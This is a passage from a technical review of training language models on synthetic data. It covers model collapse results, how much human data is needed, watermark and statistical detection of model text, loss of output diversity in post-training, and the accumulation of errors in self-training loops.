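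Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, generated 100,000 answers with it, kept the 55,000 that were short enough, and trained new models on different mixtures of real and generated examples. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share explained 34%. Adding about 1,024 generated examples helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. When there were more real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised the loss. Some purely real datasets outperformed mixtures containing ten times as many real examples.

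These results may not hold for data from a stronger teacher, because the researchers generated the data with the same small model they then trained. Test loss measures how well a model predicts the HelpSteer2 answers, so a model that answers correctly in a different style can score badly.

### A fixed share of wrong data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however large the dataset becomes. This seems to contradict the accumulation results.

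Their basic example is also linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share p of the n examples takes its y values from the wrong weights. Let c² be the average squared difference between the wrong and the right values. When n is much larger than d,

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. Least squares treats all examples alike, so with enough data it converges to weights a fraction p of the way from the right ones to the wrong ones. The predictions are then off by p times the full difference, and squaring this error gives p²c².

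With σ² = 1, d = 10 and c² = 1, a 10% synthetic share creates an error floor of 0.01. Sampling error is already that small at 1,000 examples, so more data can at best halve the total error. With a 1% share, the example in the paper's abstract, the floor is 0.0001, and sampling error falls to that level at 100,000 examples. With the 0.1% share that Ott cites, sampling error reaches the floor at 10 million examples. A small share of moderately good synthetic data therefore does little harm until the dataset is very large. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives a similar floor for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method on which neural network training is based.

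In an experiment with GPT-2 models trained on simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. Dohmatob and colleagues expect this improvement to plateau eventually, but the experiment used high-quality synthetic stories and did not establish a plateau.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fixed the amount of data per round and asked whether error stays finite as rounds continue indefinitely. Dohmatob and colleagues let the dataset grow and asked whether error falls to zero. An error that stays at 1.6 times E₁ is finite but does not fall to zero.

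The accumulation proof and *Strong Model Collapse* also assume different faults in the generator. In the accumulation proof, the generated data are wrong only because the first model learned from a limited sample, so a larger original sample would reduce E₁ and every later error. In *Strong Model Collapse*, c² stays the same however much data the developer collects. The tax assistant's wrong filing deadline is a fault of the second kind, since generating more answers repeats the wrong date.

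### How much human data is enough

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied chains that keep one fixed set of real data and add output from the newest model only. Each round continues training the previous model. With λ generated examples for every real one, the process is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model this type of network can represent. L measures how much the curvature of the training objective can change from one example to another, and α measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the best parameters. If the network can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, or more than two real examples for each generated one. A network that can't match the data as closely needs a larger share of real data.

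"Stable" means that a model that starts close enough to the best parameters will move back towards them. The theorem gives no guarantee if the first model is poor, but chains that break the condition can still do well. In an experiment with generated faces, retraining on an equal mix of real and synthetic images gave about the same quality as retraining on real images alone.

Developers may also receive new human data every round without knowing which examples are human. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. A share s of each round's new data comes from the previous model, and the learner keeps everything. When the task is to estimate an average, the variance of the estimate over t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t if s is at most 50%, and in proportion to 1/t^(2(1−s)) if s is higher. Halving the variance takes about four times as many rounds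 at s = 75%, and 32 times as many at 90%. At 100%, the variance ends up π²/6 times as large as in the first round, so the learner would do better to ignore everything after that round.

A classification error can become permanent. Suppose the tax assistant must decide whether a certain rare type of cross-border worker owes a tax, but its first dataset contains no such case and it guesses wrong. The case appears in later rounds, but a share s of the answers comes from the assistant and repeats the mistake. Ordinary error minimization picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, so the assistant corrects itself only once right answers catch up with wrong ones. If s is above one half, this may never happen. The chance that wrong answers lead from the first example onwards and never lose that lead is 2s − 1, which is 50% for s = 75%.

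Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods avoid this problem. One method compares each new answer with the previous model's answer. Any answer that differs must have come from a human, so it shows where the model is wrong. The proof assumes that human answers are always right and that the learner can query the previous model. It also covers only yes-or-no questions with one correct answer, while an open-ended question has many good answers that differ from the model's.

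In 2026, Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported a far smaller requirement, that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse even if all the other data are generated. The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), adds one outside data point in every round. Physical Review Letters published the work in May 2026, and ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, lists Di Sarra as a fourth author.

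The result concerns exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. Suppose the number of steps in an answer follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. A model that repeatedly fits such a distribution to its own output will eventually produce only zeros. If each round includes one human answer, the mean instead keeps fluctuating around 4, with a long-run standard deviation of about 1.4. That standard deviation is about the same whether the round also contains a thousand generated answers or a million, but the mean moves more slowly when there are more of them.

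Averaging just two human answers would give the same standard deviation of 1.4, so the model escapes collapse but remains inaccurate. One human example per round would also do little to keep the tail covered. If the copier from the tax example received one new human question each round, a cross-border question would arrive about once in 1,000 rounds. Jangjoo and colleagues also point out that their theory assumes far fewer parameters than large neural networks have, and that these networks work in a very different regime.

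### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase. Other definitions describe collapse as variance shrinking to zero, rare cases disappearing, or invented content appearing. In December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still noted that the field had no general definition.

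Two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on accumulating data. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth in error as collapse, so they cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

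Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on replacing all the data, which they consider unrealistic, but that the threat to the tail of the distribution is real. Three of the four also worked on *Collapse or Thrive?*, so they are not assessing the case for accumulation independently. Their argument also concerns pretraining on web data. Replacement is more plausible in post-training, where a small dataset can change completely from one model to the next.

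A model's average error can stay bounded even if it gets every rare case wrong. If one question in 1,000 concerns cross-border work, getting them all wrong adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. Accumulation protects rare cases that appear in the original data. In the copier example, the chance that cross-border questions are missing stays at 13.5% instead of rising each round. But if the original 2,000 questions included none, the copier will never produce one.

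### Human prompts and human answers

In post-training, developers can keep human prompts without human answers, as Ai2 did with some of the prompts for Olmo 3. This helps preserve the range of requests, but errors in the answers can still build up. In the regression chains, error grew when each round's generated outputs replaced the previous ones, even though every round reused the original inputs.

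Instruction backtranslation takes its answers from human writing and uses a model to write the instructions. Those instructions may cover fewer of the requests that real users make.

A team that can afford only some human answers should probably spend the money on areas where the generator is consistently wrong or that its outputs rarely cover. Elsewhere, an answer's accuracy matters more than whether a human wrote it. The floor p²c² applies to any data that depart from the target, including careless human answers. Answers from a strong teacher model may have a smaller c² than those from hurried annotators, and verifier checks can reduce it further.

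Human examples can also be given more weight in training. Dohmatob and colleagues weighted human and synthetic data differently in their regression model and found that, with plenty of real data, the best weight for flawed synthetic data was close to zero. This result would not hold if the generator's answers matched the target.

### Detecting model-written text

All of this requires knowing which examples people wrote. The most reliable method is to record the source when an example enters the dataset. These records can still be wrong, since a contractor paid to write answers may paste them from a chatbot. Text from the web often comes with no record of whether a person wrote it.

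A developer that stores its models' outputs can search new data for copies. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyses an idealized version of this. A generator sees valid sentences from an unknown language, mixed with its own earlier output, and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. If a known number of examples is enough without the mixing, the generator can succeed with the same number by ignoring copies of its own output, provided it limits what it produces at the start. Under weaker guarantees, the mixing makes some solvable problems unsolvable. One difficulty is that a filter loses real evidence when it deletes a sentence that a person wrote but the generator had already produced.

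Watermarks can identify model-generated text even when nobody has stored a copy of it. In a common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as preferred at each position, and the generator makes those tokens slightly more likely. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 preferred ones, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 140 is strong evidence of a watermark, at more than five standard deviations above average. In a 20-token answer, the same 70% rate is less than two standard deviations above average and is weak evidence. Paraphrasing weakens the signal, and developers can detect only watermarks whose keys they have.

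Other detectors use statistical signs such as low perplexity. They need no cooperation from whoever runs the generator, but they can misclassify plain human writing as model output and miss unusual generated text.

Even an imperfect detector can help considerably. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 supposedly human answers come from a model, and that a detector removes 90% of these but also 5% of the human ones. The synthetic share falls from 20% to 2.6%, which lowers the floor p²c² by a factor of about 60 if the model answers it misses are no worse than those it catches. However, the dataset also loses 4,000 human answers. If most of those came from people who write in a plain style or in a second language, the cleaned dataset would have fewer errors but also less coverage.

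## Why one round of generation is already narrow

Generated data can lack rare cases before any model has trained on it. When a post-trained model is given the same open-ended request many times, most of its answers are variations on a few ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. A developer who repeatedly asks a model for "a new tax question" can expect similar repetition.

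### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is named after two findings: a single model repeats itself, and different models give similar responses. The study took 100 open-ended requests that users had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. It describes 25 of the models in detail. To compare responses, the study used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they match and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

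When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

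For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that responses to different requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, language and format. They reexamined responses from 43 of the models, looking at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition is real but smaller than the first comparison suggests.

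Neither study collected a usable set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. That would matter if the aim were to imitate how often people use each metaphor. A developer who wants examples of many metaphors has a problem either way, because 90.2% of the 43 models' responses used the river and 4.5% used the next most common metaphor, the thief.

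### How post-training concentrates probability

Base models produce much more varied output than post-trained models. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the change at the token level using the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has for each next token. To calculate it, they take the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p, average it over the output, and raise e to that average. A model that always had four equally likely options would have a branching factor of 4.

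In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-trained models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was often widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained model. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 250,000 equally likely openings, and the post-trained model would have two or three.

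The training stage that narrows output most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% for SFT and 25.6% for DPO.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through their training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table gives the diversity after each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

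| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL only, average of six models | – | – | 93 |

The RL-only models kept their variety but were much less accurate than Think. They scored 50 to 61% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Think scored 93%.

SFT narrows a model when the teachers' answers are already narrow. Preference training can narrow it through the objective, which is usually to maximize a reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, the odds of an answer over one that scores just 0.3 lower rise about 20-fold, so a small difference in reward can nearly eliminate the lower-scoring answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement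 Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, under common settings, the objective's optimal distribution is itself concentrated, so better optimization would only bring the model closer to it.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

Rewards usually come from human preferences, and people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

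r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + noise.

Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and π_ref is its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical the text is. The weight α is positive if raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The second factor is the same for equally useful answers, so training raises each one's base probability to the power γ, which acts like a low temperature applied to whole answers. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the equivalent temperature is 0.5.

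Suppose the base model writes each of ten common kinds of tax question 9% of the time and each of a hundred rare kinds, including cross-border work, 0.1% of the time. For simplicity, each kind counts as a single answer, and all are equally useful. With γ = 2, the rare kinds' combined share drops from 10% to about 0.12%. A batch of 2,000 questions then contains two or three rare ones on average instead of 200, and the chance that it has none about cross-border work rises from 13.5% to about 98%.

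To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects good judgement. The test also measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates therefore support the direction of the effect but do not give a value for γ.

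Raters' preferences also cannot explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models continue poems. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss occurred before preference training began.

### Identical prompts and imitated examples

The prompt can make the narrowing worse. If every request has the same wording, every answer comes from the same distribution, and a larger batch mostly adds more of the most common answers. The format around the request also affects variety. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that current prompting conventions may suppress it.

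Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for a metaphor, on 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. These two general requests for originality reduced the most common idea from 48% of the classifiable responses to about 35%, but did not clearly bring in new ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. Instead of asking for originality, developers can name a different topic or persona in each prompt.

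Many prompts also include example tasks. A language model tends to imitate the text it is given, so the examples can set the subject, length and format of what it generates. Each Self-Instruct prompt includes six of the 175 human-written tasks, so a subject covered by only one of those tasks would appear in about 3.4% of prompts, and a subject covered by none would appear only if the model introduced it.

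Indirect evidence for this kind of influence comes from experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which a base model wrote answers but a small post-trained model supplied a word whenever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the start, were enough to lower the branching factor of the rest of the answer. Inserting random tokens temporarily raised the branching factor. The experiments did not use example tasks, so how much example tasks narrow the output remains uncertain.

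### Why temperature changes wording more than content

Raising the temperature does little to vary the subject of a text, which may depend on just one or two tokens, and it makes every other token more random too. Suppose that at the deciding token a model gives its most likely subject a probability of 99% and an alternative 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the alternative's probability to only about 4.5%.

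The same increase in temperature, from 1 to 1.5, raises the probability of unsuitable tokens far more. If 1,000 such tokens share a total probability of 0.1% at each position, their share rises to about 9%. Nine in ten texts of 100 tokens would contain none of them at temperature 1, but almost every text would contain several at 1.5. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the unsuitable tokens, but it also removes the alternative subject, because the most likely subject has more than 90% of the probability.

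Wording varies easily because it can change at many points in an answer. Even a branching factor of 1.2 gives a 100-token answer about 80 million effective versions, most of which can be paraphrases. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a story-writing task, a score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

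In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model chose travel destinations from about 300 airports. When asked for one destination at a time, it returned very few different ones at both temperature 0.2 and temperature 1.0, but it spread the probability over about 35 when asked to write out a whole distribution. The divergence between these choices and the written distribution was 0.64 at temperature 0.2 and 0.61 at 1.0, where 0 would mean they were identical.

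Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the most probable one. They report that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p is a poor test case, since human ratings collected by its own developers show no gain in variety. This weakens the result as evidence against other sampling methods, but it does not show that any of them would increase variety.

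### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy, changes the request instead. The prompt asks for several responses, for example five, each with a probability. It can ask for responses from the full distribution or only from its tail, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore produces the model's most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a plausible distribution, which has to contain several jokes.

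Models seem to encode more variety than appears in their samples. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models described how answers vary within a human population more accurately than they reproduced that variation when asked for one person's answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution over US states, its answer came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. Direct requests for a state mostly produced names such as California and Texas.

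Verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on diversity as direct requests across poems, stories and jokes. After DPO, the Tulu model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests. Larger models benefited more. Asking for too many responses at once lowered their quality, so the researchers usually asked for five per call.

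A plain request for a list may provide much of the benefit, because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For poems and stories, lists helped much less, and most of the gain came from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers within 100 attempts using the plain request, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

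The time metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Most of the rare ones came from responses that offered several metaphors at once, and 26 of the 37 distinct metaphors appeared only in such responses.

One experiment tested whether the extra variety makes better training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with every method. Qwen3-32B supplied the answers, and three smaller models trained on the results. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. The average after training depended on how the questions had been requested:

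| Request | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One question at a time | 30.6 |
| A list of five | 34.3 |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation | 37.5 |

Models trained on questions written one at a time became worse than before. The methods may have produced questions that differed in difficulty as well as variety, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

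### Using several generators

Mixing data from several models helps to the extent that the models tend to write different kinds of question. Suppose that two questions from the same model have only a 30% chance of being of different kinds, and that this is true of each of two models. An even mix raises the chance to 65% if the models never write the same kinds of question, but leaves it at 30% if they write the same kinds in the same proportions.

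Current models answer more alike than a developer would like. Among the 617 time metaphors that made a single comparison, 85.1% compared time to a river, although the responses came from 15 models and three companies. Jiang and colleagues also selected the 50 most similar responses to each request from their 25 models, and found that each set included responses from about eight models. The number would be 1 if every model had its own way of answering, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause of the similarity, but suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output.

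Olmo 3 offers some evidence for using more teachers. The Think model had two teachers and kept 38% of the base model's variety after SFT. The Instruct model started from that SFT checkpoint and trained on broader data, including answers from several OpenAI models, which raised the figure to 62%. The new data also left out the reasoning and added tool use, so the number of teachers was not the only change. After DPO and RL, Instruct ended with slightly less variety than Think. Karouzos and colleagues still advise against relying on one or two teachers, but expect that broader data may slow the loss of variety without changing how much is eventually lost.

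Different generators can also come from a single model. Wen and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt*, found that fine-tuning a code model on 15% of a synthetic dataset gave about the same accuracy as using all of it. So they divided the data by its influence on the model's answers, trained a small add-on for each part, and chose an add-on at random for each response. This made the model's programs more varied without reducing accuracy. The method relies on differences already in the dataset, so it is unlikely to supply subjects the dataset lacks.

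*No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that learns which model gives the most varied answers to each prompt. A developer without a router could compare a few hundred outputs from each candidate model to see whether a second model adds new subjects or only new phrasing.

### Where narrow output is wanted

Some narrowing is an improvement. The tax assistant should give the same filing deadline every time, even though the questions about it should vary. When answers to a factual question differ, it is often because some of them are wrong.

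Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring variety again among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained, so post-training had mostly removed wrong programs. On mathematics problems, 57 to 64% of the loss remained. The figure was 83% on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that many different texts can satisfy.

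Uniform answers also make it harder to catch mistakes by sampling repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points. It raised Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same and already 93% correct. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, the most common answer was less accurate than a single sampled answer for every model tested. A filter that keeps the most common answer will therefore let a mistake through when the generator gives it more often than any other answer.

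## How mistakes are copied and added to

A mistake that gets through the filter becomes training data, and the next model may inherit the error by learning it as fact. The next model also makes new errors, because it learns its training data imperfectly and is asked questions that the data do not cover. Fine-tuning on true answers can cause errors if the answers contain facts the model did not already know. Fact-checking the data removes inherited errors but cannot prevent this last kind, because the answers are already true.

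### A simple recurrence

As an illustration, let e(t) be the share of wrong answers in round t. Suppose that each round makes a share u of the right answers wrong and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. Then

e(t+1) = e(t)(1 − r) + (1 − e(t))u.

Repairs can come from a verifier, from new human data, or from what the model learned in pretraining. If the first dataset has no errors, u is 5%, and r is zero, 22.6% of answers are wrong after five rounds, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. If r is 20% instead, the share is 15.3% after five rounds and levels off at u/(u + r), or 20%, where each round repairs as many answers as it spoils.

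The limit does not depend on the starting share of unacceptable answers. In the Self-Instruct audit, that share was 42%. From there, the same values of u and r would lower it to about 25% in five rounds.

### Random and systematic errors

The recurrence treats each answer as if the next model copied it separately. In practice, a model learns from many examples that bear on the same question, so random errors can cancel out, while a systematic error can spread from most of the answers to all of them. Suppose the tax data mention one filing deadline many times, with the correct date in 60% of cases and ten different wrong dates in 4% each. A model that learns these frequencies and always picks its most probable answer will give the correct date every time. If a single wrong date makes up 60% of the mentions, the model will give that date every time.

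Comparing answers from independent models can help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on arithmetic, then had them write the answers to slightly harder problems for the next round. Five models with different random seeds were right 31% of the time on average when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers. When at least four of them agreed, their shared answer was right 93.3% of the time. The vote achieves this accuracy by discarding problems on which fewer than four models agree. If all problems were equally hard and the models erred independently, four or more would agree on the right answer for only about 3.5% of problems.

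Voting is less effective when the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. A second strong model added as a check may therefore catch fewer errors than its accuracy suggests.

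Voting among several answers from one model can have the same problem. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small vision-language model wrote seven answers per item, trained on the consensus answers and repeated the process, but its accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the seven answers were nearly alike, so training reinforced early mistakes and the consensus came to reflect the model's biases. Other self-labelling loops have improved, however. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) used RL on a model's own answers to mathematics problems, with a selection step, and the share of correct answers rose steadily over three rounds.

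### Errors that cause further errors

The recurrence also keeps u constant, although training on wrong answers can make a model worse at new problems. If u is instead 5% plus 0.3 times the current share of wrong answers, and r is still 20%, that share levels off at 50% instead of 20%.

Lee and colleagues observed this kind of feedback and call it an error avalanche. They first trained models on two million correct addition examples of up to 10 digits. In each round, the current model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and the researchers added these problems and answers to the training set. Accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. Since many wrong answers were too short, the researchers tried discarding any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the models scored above 98% on numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. When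 the models wrote numbers with the last digit first, which makes addition easier for them, they reached 100 digits without any filter.

The researchers added wrong answers in round 5 or round 20, then continued for five more rounds to see how much error would start an avalanche. Missing digits and digits that were off by one, which are typical mistakes for the models, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. The models tolerated more errors in round 20 than in round 5.

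They did not unlearn their old mistakes, though. As training continued, accuracy fell on 19-digit problems that a model had once answered wrongly, even when the model went on to solve longer problems. In the recurrence, r was close to zero for these answers, but u did not have to rise. The exact thresholds are unlikely to apply elsewhere, because most of the models had only 14 million parameters and each problem had a single right answer.

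### Continued pretraining on a model's own text

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found that models of a more practical size also get worse when they train on their own unfiltered text, though it tested only one family, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The experiment used continued pretraining, so the data contained no purpose-written instruction-answer pairs. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started from either an empty prompt or an opening of 3 or 64 tokens from its pretraining data.

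The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results after three rounds. The score is an average over six benchmarks. Diversity is one minus the average embedding similarity between pairs of generated texts. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the generated text to original pretraining text.

| Opening | Score | Perplexity on pretraining text | Diversity | GPT-4o preference |
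|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | – | – |
| None | 58.6 | 11.84 | 0.218 | 1.4% |
| 3 tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 | 0.200 | 1.4% |
| 64 tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 | 0.195 | 12.9% |

The larger model's score fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. These losses are small, but all six chains ended below their starting point. With an empty prompt, the smaller model lost 3.0 of its 29.0 points on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, but only 0.4 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The larger model lost 1.5 points on each, so these results don't show that factual recall always suffers most.

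The training settings are an unlikely cause, according to a control experiment that used a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of OLMo 2's own recipe. After this training, the smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3. The paper also reports that the smaller model rose to 66.3 after training on more of its original pretraining data. That figure is hard to believe because it depends on a 19-point gain on one benchmark from a kind of text already used in huge quantities to train the model.

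Loss of diversity does not fully explain the decline in scores. Diversity fell along with the scores over the rounds in most chains, but the text written from 64-token openings was the least diverse and lowered the smaller model's score the least. GPT-4o's judgements match the scores better. It preferred the generated text less often as the rounds went on, and it rated the text from 64-token openings highest.

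Neither measure is precise enough to determine the cause. An average over pairs of texts can miss the loss of rare subjects, as can H, the chance that two draws differ. GPT-4o judged clarity, coherence, factual accuracy and several other qualities together, so its preferences do not show how much of the damage came from false statements.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that successful self-improvement depends on outside information that people build into the prompts and filters. Their results support the first claim for unguided text over three rounds. Their test of the second was limited. They sorted the generated text by perplexity and trained on one third of it. Even the best third produced no gain after one round, leaving the score at 59.9.

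### Fluent text with wrong answers

A model can lose factual accuracy while still writing well. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-trained model, on 8,000 short Wikipedia passages. In each round, the previous model's continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text. The researchers then tested the model on 100 MMLU questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions.

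The model got worse in three stages. At first its answers were mostly right. Next, it still answered in the requested form and with high confidence, but more of its answers were wrong. Finally, it stopped following the instructions and wrote repetitive or meaningless text. The model spent a long time in the middle stage when 25% or 50% of its training text was generated, but passed through it quickly when all of the text was generated.

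One history question asked what the Spanish wanted in America. Before training, the model gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, a probability of 99.9%. In the 50% chain, it had switched by round 4 to "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 93%, and it still chose this answer in round 12. In the 25% chain, it had switched by round 6. The question included a passage to interpret, so the change may reflect poorer reading as well as lost knowledge.

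Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. On US history questions in the 50% chain, accuracy over ten rounds averaged 72% with prompts that asked for a short answer, 58% with ordinary multiple choice, and 41% with prompts that included solved examples. Accuracy collapsed in rounds 8, 7 and 6 respectively. Keisha and colleagues think the solved examples gave the damaged model more patterns to imitate. Prompt length is another possible reason, because the training passages had only 64 tokens and a prompt with several solved history questions is much longer. Either way, someone who tests with only one format can mistake a lost ability to handle that format for lost knowledge.

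Restricting the training text to one domain slowed the decline. Accuracy on world religions fell by about 0.05 percentage points per round when the model was trained on passages related to that subject, compared with 0.84 when it was trained on general Wikipedia text. The comparison does not cover other subjects, where the narrower data might have done more harm. All these results come from one small model.

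Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, looked for the same kind of decline in code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on 50,000 Python samples, had it generate a new set of the same size, and trained the next model on that set alone. They repeated this for ten rounds and used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each round's code. The average perplexity and its spread both increased over the rounds.

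The researchers take this as a sign that errors accumulate, though a correct program can also have high perplexity if it is unusual. They did not test whether the programs worked, so the experiment shows that the code drifted from the original but not how many bugs the drift introduced.

### Imitating a stronger model

In the early 2020s, many developers hoped to avoid such problems by training on answers from a stronger model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 other examples. A narrower one contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions.

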